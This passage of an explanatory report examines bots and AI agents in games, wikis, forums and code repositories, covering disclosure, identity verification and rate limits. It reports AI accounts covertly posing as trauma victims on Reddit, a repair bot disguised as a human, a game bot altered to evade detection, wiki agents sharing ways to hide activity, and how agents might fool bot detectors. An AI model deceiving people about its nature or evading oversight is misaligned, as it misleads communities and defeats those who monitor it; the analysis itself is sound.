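A publisher can also compete with gold farmers. Jagex sells an item called a bond for real money, $6.99 at the time of Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues' study. The buyer can sell the bond for game gold to another player, who can exchange it for 14 days of membership. This lets players who are short of time buy gold legally, and others get membership without spending real money. The sale creates no new gold because it only moves gold from one player to another.

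But a million gold cost $4.17 on average through official bonds and about $0.50 from illicit sellers. Some players evidently preferred to pay more than eight times as much rather than risk a scam or a ban, while others kept buying on the black market.

The illicit price of gold stayed the same after Jagex introduced its 1% tax. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues infer that the tax hardly affected illicit trade, but they could observe only the price of the gold, not how much people bought. Even if the sellers had passed on the whole tax, a million gold would have cost only half a cent more.

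### Glider goes to court

Glider was a bot that played World of Warcraft for its users. Michael Donnelly's company, MDY Industries, sold it for $15 as a way to "escape the grind", the repetitive work of gaining levels and collecting resources. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect Glider and block its users. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011), MDY then changed Glider so that Warden wouldn't detect it.

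In October 2006 Blizzard's representatives went to Donnelly's home and threatened to sue unless he stopped selling Glider and handed over the profits. MDY sued first, asking for a ruling that Glider was legal. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider broke their licence, so they made an illegal copy every time they loaded the game into their computer's memory. On that theory, MDY was helping people infringe copyright.

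MDY lost in the district court, but in December 2010 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected Blizzard's copyright theory. As Reed Smith (2010) explains, the judges agreed that using a bot broke the licence, but the breach was too loosely connected to copyright to make the copies illegal. MDY was still liable under the US law against circumventing technical protection because it helped players get around Warden. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Appeals Court*, the court overturned a judgment of roughly $6.5 million and sent the case back for a trial on Blizzard's claim that MDY had wrongly interfered with its contracts with players.

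The case made hiding a bot legally riskier than running one, at least for those who sell the software. The developer of an AI agent that disguises itself to get past a game's detection system could face a similar claim. The court did not decide whether bots damage a game's economy.

### Boring work and people who farm for a living

Glider's users had a reasonable complaint about the grind. One commenter on Virtually Blind, who had never used a bot, described spending 35 hours collecting over 700 items, at 20 an hour, to win the favour of a single group of characters. Lee and colleagues report that Lineage's designers expected people to play three hours a day for three and a half years to join the best players, which comes to more than 3,800 hours.

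If many people want to automate part of a game, its designers should consider shortening that part. Some publishers have added automation themselves. *Trading Behind-the-Scene*, a study of gold farming through auctions, notes that makers of mobile games do this because complicated actions are awkward on a phone. When everyone can use the same automatic features, the designers can set rewards and prices to match. A player who secretly runs Glider, by contrast, gets ahead because others follow the rules.

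Gold farming is also a job. Kwon and colleagues describe farmers, probably from poorer regions, who play all day and earn at least as much as they would from ordinary work. Some of the Aion farmers they identified played by hand. In the simple example, a person who farms for 12 hours a day creates 1,200 gold, half as much as a bot but six times as much as a casual player, so human farmers affect prices too. But a ban can take away their income, and bots that drive down the real-money price of gold also reduce human farmers' earnings.

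Players who hunt for bots can easily mistake these workers for programs. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) describes World of Warcraft players who tested suspicious characters by starting a conversation. Many farmers didn't speak much English, so a clumsy answer might come from a person.

### When the player is a language model

A conversation is an even worse test now that AI agents can talk and are getting better at playing. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presented an agent built on the Gemini language model as a companion for people in 3D games. *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026) reports that the company is also using EVE Online, a space game with large player-run markets, to study long-term memory and planning. In October 2026, four Gemini agents defeated Minecraft's final monster without human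 help by sharing tips and learning from each other's mistakes, according to *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026).

These are research projects and demonstrations rather than gold farms. NCSoft's and Blizzard's recent warnings concern botting and real-money trading, with no special case for language models. An agent that plays unattended would presumably count as a bot under such rules, no matter how human it seems.

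Detectors that look for repetitive behaviour would catch an agent less easily than a script, because the agent could chat, explore and switch to another resource when the price of the first one fell. But Lee and colleagues found that characters with more repetitive behaviour tended to earn more, so an agent that varied its behaviour would probably earn less. Selling gold could also expose the agent, because it has to hand over what it collects. *Show Me Your Account* (2019) presents a detector that can use financial patterns to find bots that otherwise behave like ordinary players. The detector would be much less useful against an agent that kept its gold and spent it as a person would.

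For now, the cost of running AI agents may protect games better than detection does. The four Minecraft agents took 27 hours and used an estimated $520 of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. If all four ran the whole time, each cost about $4.80 an hour. Lee and colleagues' figures for Lineage imply that a bot there earned at most about 21 cents an hour. The comparison is rough because the games and dates differ, but at that price a gold farmer could hardly afford to have a model choose every step.

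The Minecraft agents wrote 2,783 programs as they played. A bot operator could likewise have an agent write a farming script, run the script cheaply, and bring the agent back when something breaks. Game updates often force bot makers to revise their programs, which gives game companies some relief from bots, but an agent that repairs its own script within minutes would take away much of that relief.

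The amount of money an agent adds to a game depends on how long it plays and how much it earns per hour, not on how human it seems. At 100 gold an hour, an agent that plays for 24 hours creates 2,400 gold. One that plays for two hours in place of its owner creates 200, the same as the owner would have, so the economic case against it is weak.

Other players may still object. In the report for Blizzard, Castronova compared a game full of bots to the Baja 1000, an off-road race in Mexico, with robots driving all the cars. Each owner would have a good reason to install a robot, but nobody would want to watch the race. This objection applies to agents that replace people whom others hoped to play with or against, and much less to a companion that a group of players has knowingly invited.

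## Should an agent disclose what it is, and how can that be checked?

Players need to know that a participant is an agent to decide whether to invite it into their group. Wiki editors and maintainers need the same information to decide how to check an agent's work and whom to contact about its mistakes. But people sometimes treat the same conduct worse when they know a machine is behind it, which gives operators a reason not to disclose. A disclosure rule will therefore mainly bind honest operators, unless others can check the disclosures or operators gain something by being honest.

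### Four things to disclose

| What an agent could disclose | What others can do with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| That it is automated | Decide how closely to check its work, and for what | Reviewers may refuse good work unread |
| Who operates it | Report a fault to someone who can fix it | The agent may name the wrong person or expose a private one |
| Which model it runs | Look for the same fault in related accounts | Unconnected operators may use the same model |
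| What its operator told it to do | Judge whether a bad edit was a mistake or the aim | The instructions may be incomplete, or the agent may depart from them |

Knowing that a contributor is automated can change what reviewers look for. Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020), in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*, put an openly labelled bot into a software project run by 11 students. The bot tidied code without changing what the program did. The students knew that it could not take into account what the original code was for, so they mainly checked its changes for errors of logic. They also saw a danger that reviewers would get used to simple suggestions from the bot and might not look carefully when it proposed something riskier.

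The operator's identity matters most after something goes wrong, and a pseudonym is enough if messages to it reach someone who can stop the agent. Wikipedia's bots work this way, but TomWikiAssist gave editors a full name they couldn't confirm. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on sites people can use anonymously, an agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it without saying who. That protects the operator's privacy, but a wiki would still need a way to pass on complaints.

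Knowing which model an agent uses helps editors trace faults. If one version of a model tends to invent page numbers in citations, editors could check other accounts that use it, but the shared model wouldn't show that those accounts belong to the same operator.

An agent's instructions are the best evidence of what its operator wanted, but they don't reliably predict what it will do. MJ Rathbun's personality file, for example, was fairly mild, and the agent could rewrite it. Publishing instructions in full might also help strangers manipulate an agent. A short public description of the task is probably more useful, because anyone can compare it with the edits. For example, editors could tell that something had gone wrong if an account described as repairing dead links started rewriting paragraphs.

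### Do people treat a labelled bot worse?

In *Among the Machines*, Murgia, Janssens and colleagues (2016) tested how users respond when a bot discloses what it is on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Their bot answered questions about error messages from git, a program that tracks changes to code. It posed as a person in the first run and identified itself as a bot in the second. The bot worked the same way in both runs, but according to Wyrich and colleagues' summary, users rated its answers significantly more negatively when it identified itself. Because one run followed the other, differences in the questions or in who was online could explain part of the gap.

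*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. They do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more in that round by betraying the other. About half the participants played against a person and half against a bot. The researchers assigned the labels at random, telling roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lying to the rest.

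People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with other people, because the bots were better at keeping cooperation going. But believing the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the partner had cooperated. The researchers then told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, and this had almost no effect.

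This is strong evidence that a label alone can reduce cooperation, at least in a game where the players can't talk, but it is weaker evidence about wikis and repositories. In the game, players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so suspicion of bots probably cost players money. In a repository, a maintainer may have good reason to be suspicious of an agent's patch, since the agent may be unable to explain the patch or look after it later.

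Labels don't always have this effect. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran ten-minute group chats about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex suggested an argument that nobody had raised. In the larger of their two experiments, which had 2,611 participants, groups without the bot averaged 15.4 distinct arguments, compared with 17.4 when it was labelled "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 when it was labelled "Alex (AI Moderator)". The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant.

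That doesn't prove the label was harmless, because the estimate for moderators is still slightly unfavorable to it. When Alex appeared as an ordinary participant in this experiment, it had no significant effect on the number of arguments people raised, with or without the label, so there was little effect for a label to reduce. Alex also required very little of people, who could use its suggestion or ignore it, whereas a pull request requires a reviewer's time and trust.

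Wyrich and colleagues' labelled bot asked for reviews, and in 41 days the students accepted 10 of its 14 pull requests and rejected none. They said they were no harder on the bot than on each other. But this was one small team that had agreed to the experiment beforehand, and the changes were simple. The bot's main disadvantage was that it couldn't ask a colleague for a review in person, as the students did for their own work.

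### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose mind changes, even partly, awards the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these discussions using AI accounts, without telling anyone.

Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. It picked out new posts that a model could answer using only knowledge from before 2024, and assigned each at random to one of three methods. The first gave language models only the post. The second also gave them the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The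 system produced 16 candidate replies, a model picked one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

Personal details seem to have added little. The comments written with them won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for those based only on the post. The rate was 9% for comments from the specially trained model and 3% for human comments.

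The comparison probably overstates how persuasive the models were relative to people. The system chose which posts to answer and sent only the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure covers direct replies of every quality. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. Still, the two better methods outperformed at least 96% of the forum's most successful human commenters, so the models were probably persuasive by the forum's standards. A delta records a public concession, and we don't know how many of those changes of opinion lasted. None of the accounts were labeled as AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the success depended on concealment.

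Besides hiding their use of AI, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. The accounts claimed a social, professional or personal identity in about 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The released set may be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

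The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking them but argued that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Disclosure would also have made it less realistic, because people who run covert influence campaigns don't label their comments. But the need for realism is a reason to study deception with people who have agreed to take part, and the forum's users had not. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users.

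The experiment may also have harmed the forum itself. The research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. On this view, the forum's members all rely on that trust, and the experiment reduced it without asking them.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. After the protests, the researchers apologised, abandoned publication and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and was preparing legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit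 Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone would not solve the problems they found. They are right, though a label would have solved one of them, because nobody would have believed that an account marked as AI was a trauma counsellor. But users still would not have known that a model had guessed their age and ethnicity to choose its arguments unless they knew the system's instructions.

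### When silence pays

*An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development* (2020) notes that bad experiences had led some developers to disguise their bots as human developers. Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2019) did this in *Repairnator patches programs automatically*, citing the Stack Overflow result. Their bot looked for failing tests in open-source projects, wrote patches and offered them under the name Luc Esape, supposedly a software engineer in their laboratory. Luc had a profile picture and looked like an eager junior developer.

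In the first half of 2018, the program-repair bot Repairnator posed as a human named Luc and proposed 12 patches, five of which maintainers merged. The researchers had no labelled bot for comparison, so we can't tell whether the disguise helped. It did mislead maintainers who asked Luc for further changes, which the bot couldn't make. The team later disclosed that Luc was a bot on every pull request, according to *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018).

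The problem gets worse when a site refuses agents altogether. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban anyone who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself but can't detect the others, only agents that hide what they are will remain.

The fewer labelled agent patches a project accepts, the larger the penalty for hiding has to be. Suppose a project accepts 60% of an agent's patches when the operator labels them and 80% when they pass as a person's, and that maintainers discover and refuse one hidden agent patch in ten. Out of 100 patches, an operator who labels them gets 60 accepted and one who hides them gets 72. To remove the advantage of hiding, each of the ten discoveries would have to make the dishonest operator lose more than 1.2 further accepted patches. If the project refuses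 all labelled patches, that figure rises to 7.2. Banning an account is a far smaller penalty than that if its owner can open a new one in five minutes, which was curl's experience.

Projects could instead hide the label from reviewers. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can't favour men. They add that people would have to agree to this in advance, because nobody can forget that a partner is a machine once they know. Blind review could protect a good patch from prejudice. But a musician's sex has no bearing on the music, whereas a reviewer may need to know whether the author can answer questions. Blind review also wouldn't reduce the number of patches.

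Baltes and colleagues propose asking every contributor for the same evidence of testing. This removes one reason to hide an agent's involvement, because an operator who doesn't disclose it must provide the same evidence. The drawback is more work for human newcomers, including those who only want to correct a typo.

A site can also give operators a reason to disclose their agents. Wikipedia, for example, relaxes some technical limits for approved bots. A repository could give labelled agents their own queue, but if nobody reviewed it, their work would in effect be refused. Most of the students in Wyrich and colleagues' study didn't feel responsible for reviewing the bot's work, and they wanted the team to put somebody in charge of it.

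The easiest improvement may be for makers of agent software to turn disclosure on by default. Many operators seem careless rather than dishonest, and a default would cover those who had never thought about disclosure, though anyone determined to hide could still turn it off. It would work best on sites that treat labelled agents fairly, because otherwise operators would soon learn to turn it off.

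### What a site can check

When a program requests a web page, it normally sends a line of text identifying itself, called a user-agent string. A well-behaved bot includes its name and a contact address. This helps a site recognise honest bots, but it proves nothing, because any program can send any text. Some companies also publish the internet addresses their agents use, which makes impersonation harder. Neither check helps much with an agent that controls an ordinary browser on its operator's computer. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that work through browsers in which their users have already logged in, so the agent's activity looks like the user's.

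Labels on commits are easy to change. Some coding tools add a line naming themselves as co-author, but git stores it as plain text that anybody can add or delete. The author's name is also only a setting. So neither the presence nor the absence of a label proves whether an agent wrote the code. Programmers can also sign a commit cryptographically, which proves that someone or something with access to a particular secret key signed it. It doesn't prove that a person wrote the code, because an agent on the programmer's computer may be able to use the same key.

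Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies signatures to web requests. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, and adds a pointer to the published key and a time at which the signature expires.
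3. The receiving site fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds that website's secret key. This is much more reliable than a name that anyone can type. A wiki's administrators could contact the website's owner with a complaint about an agent, or block that owner's agents without blocking everyone else who uses the same cloud service.

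Signing an agent's requests doesn't prove that the agent behaves well or that its owner is honest. If an AI company signs the requests of all its customers' agents with one key, the site learns the company's name but not the customer's. An operator with a bad record can buy another web address and start again. The site's server receives the signature, but its editors don't see it, so a wiki would have to display the result of the signature check beside each edit for volunteers to benefit.

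The agents on DseWiki shared ways to hide their activity, and an agent that does that may also leave out its signature if signing is left to it. A company could instead sign requests as they leave its network. Then even if an agent bypassed its restrictions, its requests would identify the company, as long as it had no other way out of the network.

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would carry more information. Each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, as each aircraft has a registration. People dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up the system's safety certificates, past incidents or whom to contact to shut it down. On DseWiki, such identifiers could have shown how many agents were behind the 3,700 names.

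An identifier is only as reliable as its issuer. If the company running the agent issues and signs it, others can check that the company vouches for the information, but not that it is true. An operator can also start a new copy of an agent with a clean record, unless the identifiers of all its agents can be traced to that operator. That link would help reviewers but could also let sites track one person's agents across the web. Pattison and colleagues' idea of proving authorisation without giving a name would reduce this risk but make it harder for a site to notice that twenty agents had one operator.

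### Behaviour proves little

When an agent isn't labeled, other people can judge what it is only from its behavior, and they often judge wrongly. The Zurich comments appeared over four months on r/changemyview, a forum devoted to argument, and according to the researchers' draft, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. Some users may have had doubts and kept them to themselves.

People can look like bots, too. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, studied Reddit users who posted the mushroom emoji repeatedly on a huge scale, which had become a way to show they belonged to the group. Graham and Carlon found that repetitive posting can be manual, automated or something in between, so repetition alone doesn't show that a program is posting.

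Automatic detectors also mistake people for bots. In *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages*, Golzadeh and colleagues tested a detector on 6,922 contributors to code repositories. After retraining, its precision was 0.80, meaning that one in five of the accounts it classified as bots belonged to people. The detector also predates today's AI agents, whose commit messages are much more varied than those of older bots.

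Falsely accusing someone of being an agent harms them. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, 180 people played with a human partner whom the researchers had described as a bot, and they too cooperated less. A newcomer whom reviewers mistake for an agent may be treated the same way. When an account behaves oddly, it is better to ask its owner about it and wait for an answer than to ban the account straight away.

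### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. An amendment gave suppliers of systems already on the market a few more months to comply with the marking rule.

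An agent that answers a reviewer's comments on a pull request is arguably interacting with that reviewer, so the duty to inform people could apply. That is harder to argue for an agent that edits an article and leaves. Another part of Article 50 requires disclosure when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, which could include some wiki articles. This requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. It also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which would exempt many hobbyists. Article 50 doesn't mention program code, so it is unclear how far its marking rule applies to a patch.

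California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A clear notice that the account is a bot is enough to comply. The law would not cover an ordinary wiki edit or pull request, even if the agent claimed to be human, but it might cover an agent that secretly promoted a product on a wiki.

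Both laws mainly concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Neither generally requires an agent to tell a wiki's editors or a project's maintainers who operates it, so an agent could comply with both and still leave them with nobody to contact.

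## How fast, and how much, should an agent act?

An agent that names its operator and does decent work can still do too much. How much is too much depends on what is scarce in the space. An agent that reads 100,000 wiki pages may slow the servers. One that sends 30 long pull requests to a small project may take up the reviewers' week. A bot on r/place that waits out every cooldown does neither, but it can still crowd other people off the canvas.

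A limit designed to protect servers may therefore do little for reviewers, and Wikipedia's best-known limit on bots is an example.

### Twenty edits a minute

Under the May 2024 text of Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot should not make more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. Operators state the planned rate when they apply, and they should choose a slower rate for jobs that can wait, such as renaming categories, than for urgent ones, such as reverting vandalism. Bots without a bot flag should also edit more slowly, because their edits show up on other people's watchlists.

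Twenty edits a minute is 28,800 a day. A volunteer who checks one edit every 30 seconds gets through 120 an hour, so ten volunteers would have to work without a break to keep up. That editing rate is acceptable for a bot that follows a fixed rule but far too fast for an agent whose edits each need reading. In DseWiki's busiest week, the agents averaged about 1.3 edits a minute, which was already more than a moderator could easily handle.

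Wikipedians have disagreed about why bots' editing speed should be limited. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), a talk page archive, an editor called Kaldari described waking up to find that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, or about eight a minute. Kaldari suggested a maximum of five a minute for a bot's first 1,000 edits, which would have allowed 600 in the same two hours. Another editor, Carl, replied that trials usually stop at 50 or 100 edits. Carl thought the main reason to slow a bot down after its trial was to spare the servers, because editors could undo its mistakes very quickly with automated tools. In a 2016 discussion on Phabricator, Wikimedia's site for tracking technical problems, Xqt disagreed and argued that the delay between edits also gives people a chance to catch a malfunctioning bot.

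Carl's argument is weaker for agents, whose mistakes can vary too much for editors to undo them as a batch. A cap on total unchecked edits is probably more useful for agents than a cap on speed, because a trial of 50 edits can produce at most 50 bad edits, whether it takes an hour or a week.

### How a bot can slow down when the servers are busy

Wikimedia keeps several copies of each database, and when many edits arrive at once, some copies fall behind the original. This delay is called lag. MediaWiki's *Maxlag parameter*, a page in the manual for the software that runs Wikipedia, explains how a bot can respond to it:

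1. The bot adds "maxlag=5" to its request, which means that the server should refuse the request if the lag is more than five seconds.
2. The server checks the lag and, if it is low enough, carries out the request.
3. If the lag is too high, the server returns an error that gives the current lag and a recommended wait.
4. The bot waits at least five seconds and tries again.

The maxlag parameter is meant to give people priority over bots. Rejecting a person's edit wastes their time, but a bot can wait until the servers are less busy. Tools may leave out the parameter if a person is waiting for the result. Unlike a fixed speed limit, maxlag lets a bot work quickly when the servers have spare capacity and makes it stop when they don't.

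The weakness of maxlag is that it only restrains programs that use it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* (2026) records that, from late March, the lag on Wikidata, Wikimedia's shared database of facts, stayed above five seconds for days. Pywikibot, a widely used program for running bots, tried 15 times over about two and a half minutes and then stopped. Meanwhile, one editor's import made about 203,000 edits in a day through QuickStatements 3.0, a bulk-editing tool that used a different interface and didn't check maxlag. The editor had assumed that it did. The owner of some bots later reported that people were asking for them to be fixed, when they were only following the maxlag rule.

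QuickStatements also limited each user to 90 edits a minute, according to its developer. That comes to 129,600 a day, so the limit evidently did not hold for the import. In January, the developer had also changed the tool to ignore the waiting times that the server requested, because they had reached six hours and users were complaining that their work had stalled. The tool used its own gradually lengthening waits instead. Ignoring the server was a poor solution, but a limit that stops ordinary work for six hours gives people a strong reason to get around it.

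The import probably wasn't the main cause of the lag. A Wikimedia engineer blamed heavy use of the Wikidata Query Service, which keeps its own copy of Wikidata. If that copy stays more than about ten minutes behind, bots that respect maxlag have to wait. In May the lag reached 51 minutes, fell, and then rose again while people were hardly using QuickStatements.

### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

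Wikidata's query service lets anyone search all of Wikidata with a question such as "Which rivers flow through three countries?" Answering a query can take a server far more work than showing a page, so fairly few queries can overload it.

On 7 May, scrapers (programs that collect data in bulk) began to do that. The partial outage ended on 11 May, almost 95 hours later, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's incident report, as summarised in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out. Six servers were answering with data more than 20 hours old, so even users who got an answer might have got an outdated one.

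Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) explains how heavy reading from the query service ended up obstructing editing on Wikidata. The service's mechanism for turning away heavy users began to turn away the Wikimedia program that copies new edits into the service, so its data fell further behind. That lag triggered the maxlag protection on Wikidata itself, which slowed down requests there as well.

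The engineers also had trouble finding the source. They based their first rate limits, imposed on Friday, on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. A scraper that sent 1,000 expensive queries in an hour would appear in that sample only about eight times. The limits missed one scraper, and the outage lasted through the weekend. On Monday the engineers examined the query service's logs, found the scraper and restricted it, and timeouts returned to their usual level. According to Novaknown, the first limits had also restricted legitimate users, and the engineers later lifted those limits.

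The Foundation said in its October statement that heavy traffic from agents it believes OpenAI operated "may have contributed" to the outage (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Greig reports millions of automated requests, millions of crawled pages and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The connection to the outage is uncertain because the incident report blames aggressive scrapers without naming OpenAI, and the Foundation has not said whether the scraper that the engineers missed was OpenAI's. The totals don't settle the question either, because the rate of traffic depends on the period they cover. For example, 300,000 queries would average about one a minute over six months, but about 52 a minute over the four days of the outage.

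The service was already fragile. It runs on Blazegraph, database software that its developers abandoned in 2018, and The Signpost reported in February that the Foundation planned to replace it by summer 2027. In January scrapers had brought the service down completely. An engineer hurriedly imposed a block, which also shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour. An operator can't tell from outside how close a service is to failing, so an agent has good reason to slow down at the first timeout instead of retrying at once.

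### Charging more for expensive requests

Bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic but only 35% of page views, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. One reason is that people tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them. A bot that reads everything also requests obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers.

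In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation began limiting requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs read and change its sites. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026) lists limits of 500 requests an hour for programs identified only by an internet address, 10,000 for programs that log in, and a much higher limit for approved bots. The Foundation calls these limits experimental, so they may change. It wanted to reduce the share of requests from unidentified programs, then about a third, and to keep heavy commercial users from overloading the servers.

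This gives operators a practical reason to identify themselves, but it also makes work for volunteers. On the Wikitech-l mailing list (2026), one volunteer objected that adding the new login method to a small script would take much longer than sending a name and contact address, which had been enough before. The Foundation answered that older login methods would still work with a small change.

The number of requests an agent makes per hour can be a poor measure of its load on a site, because some requests take more work to serve than others. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Nakavo*, a two-person company building a travel app reports that Wikimedia's servers refused its requests after about 150, although it had believed it could make 5,000 an hour. The app sometimes downloaded original images when smaller versions would have done, and its developers saw no more refusals after switching to smaller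 ones. In July 2026, Crossref, which maintains records of scholarly publications, adopted limits based on the type of request. Its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains that a few users were making large volumes of complex requests from several internet addresses.

### Why the wait grows before the reviewers reach their limit

Reviewers can check only so many changes a day, and moving the work to a quieter server doesn't raise that limit. Suppose a project's maintainers can check 20 changes a day and people send 12. Eight AI agents sending one change a day each would use up the remaining capacity. With 100 such agents, 112 changes would arrive daily and the backlog would grow by 92 a day.

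After ten days, 920 changes are waiting. If the maintainers work through them in order, the next person to send a change will wait 46 days, even though no agent has sent more than one change a day.

Delays become a problem well before the eighth agent. Utilisation, the number of changes that arrive divided by the number the reviewers can check, starts at 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The simplest queue model assumes that changes arrive at random and that some take much longer to check than others. In that model, if λ changes arrive each day and reviewers can check μ, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days. The table assumes that the maintainers work eight hours a day and counts only those hours.

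| Agents | Changes a day | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60% | 1 hour | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 2 hours | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | 90% | 4 hours | 9 |
| 7 | 19 | 95% | 8 hours | 19 |
| 8 | 20 | 100% | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
| 100 | 112 | 560% | Keeps rising | Grows by 92 a day |

The first four agents together add an hour to the average wait, but the seventh alone adds four hours, because reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. At 60% utilisation, they soon clear the backlog from a busy day, but at 95% they have so little spare time that the next busy day often comes before they have caught up.

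Real queues differ from this model. If every change took the same time to check, the wait before a review began would be half as long. But agents often send their work in bursts, as one account did at DataFusion, which makes the wait longer. Maintainers can also review people's work before agents' work. People would then usually get a decision within an hour or two, even with 100 agents, and all the delay would fall on the agents.

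### What to limit

In the example, maintainers who want decisions within four working hours on average can accept six changes a day from agents. The example doesn't cover how to enforce that limit or divide the six changes among agents.

| What the project limits | How the limit fails | Whom it wrongly holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | An operator opens more accounts | People with a lot of legitimate work to do |
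| Each operator | The operator hides, or there are too many operators | Customers of an AI company that the site treats as one operator |
| All agents together | Agents pose as people, or a few fast ones take every place | Careful agents that arrive later |
| Unreviewed work | Operators put more into each change | Reliable contributors whose reviewers are slow |
| Newcomers more than contributors with a good record | Operators build a record with easy changes | Good newcomers |
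| Those who won't pay a deposit or fee | Wealthy operators simply pay | People with little money |

Account limits are the easiest to enforce, but it is hard to choose a number. In *rate limit edits and moves*, Simpson (2006) described an account that did nothing for more than a week and then renamed nearly 100 Wikipedia pages in seven minutes. Simpson proposed limiting everyone, including administrators, to one such move a minute, but the developers declined. In a later debate on Wikimedia Phabricator, one participant thought 50 edits in ten minutes was probably too strict for ordinary users, because some people make large batches of legitimate edits, and suggested starting with 1,000 a minute, which is 200 times that rate. A limit loose enough for those people does almost nothing to restrain an agent, and the agent's operator can get around it by opening a second account.

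Operator limits close that loophole if the site knows who the operators are. The Wikimedia Foundation's API guidelines define an operator as anyone who deploys software that calls its APIs, including bots that somebody else wrote. Operators may not get around a limit, and they must follow instructions in API responses to slow down. But according to a design document on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation doesn't know who the operator is for many requests. And in the queue example, 100 unconnected operators with one agent each would all stay within a limit of one change a day while the backlog grew by 92.

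Only a limit on all agents together prevents that. If 100 operators shared the six daily places equally, each could send one change about every 17 days. The project would have to assign places by rotation or lottery, because otherwise the fastest program would take all six just after midnight. A strict shared limit gives operators another reason to pass their agents off as people, so it depends heavily on operators disclosing their agents.

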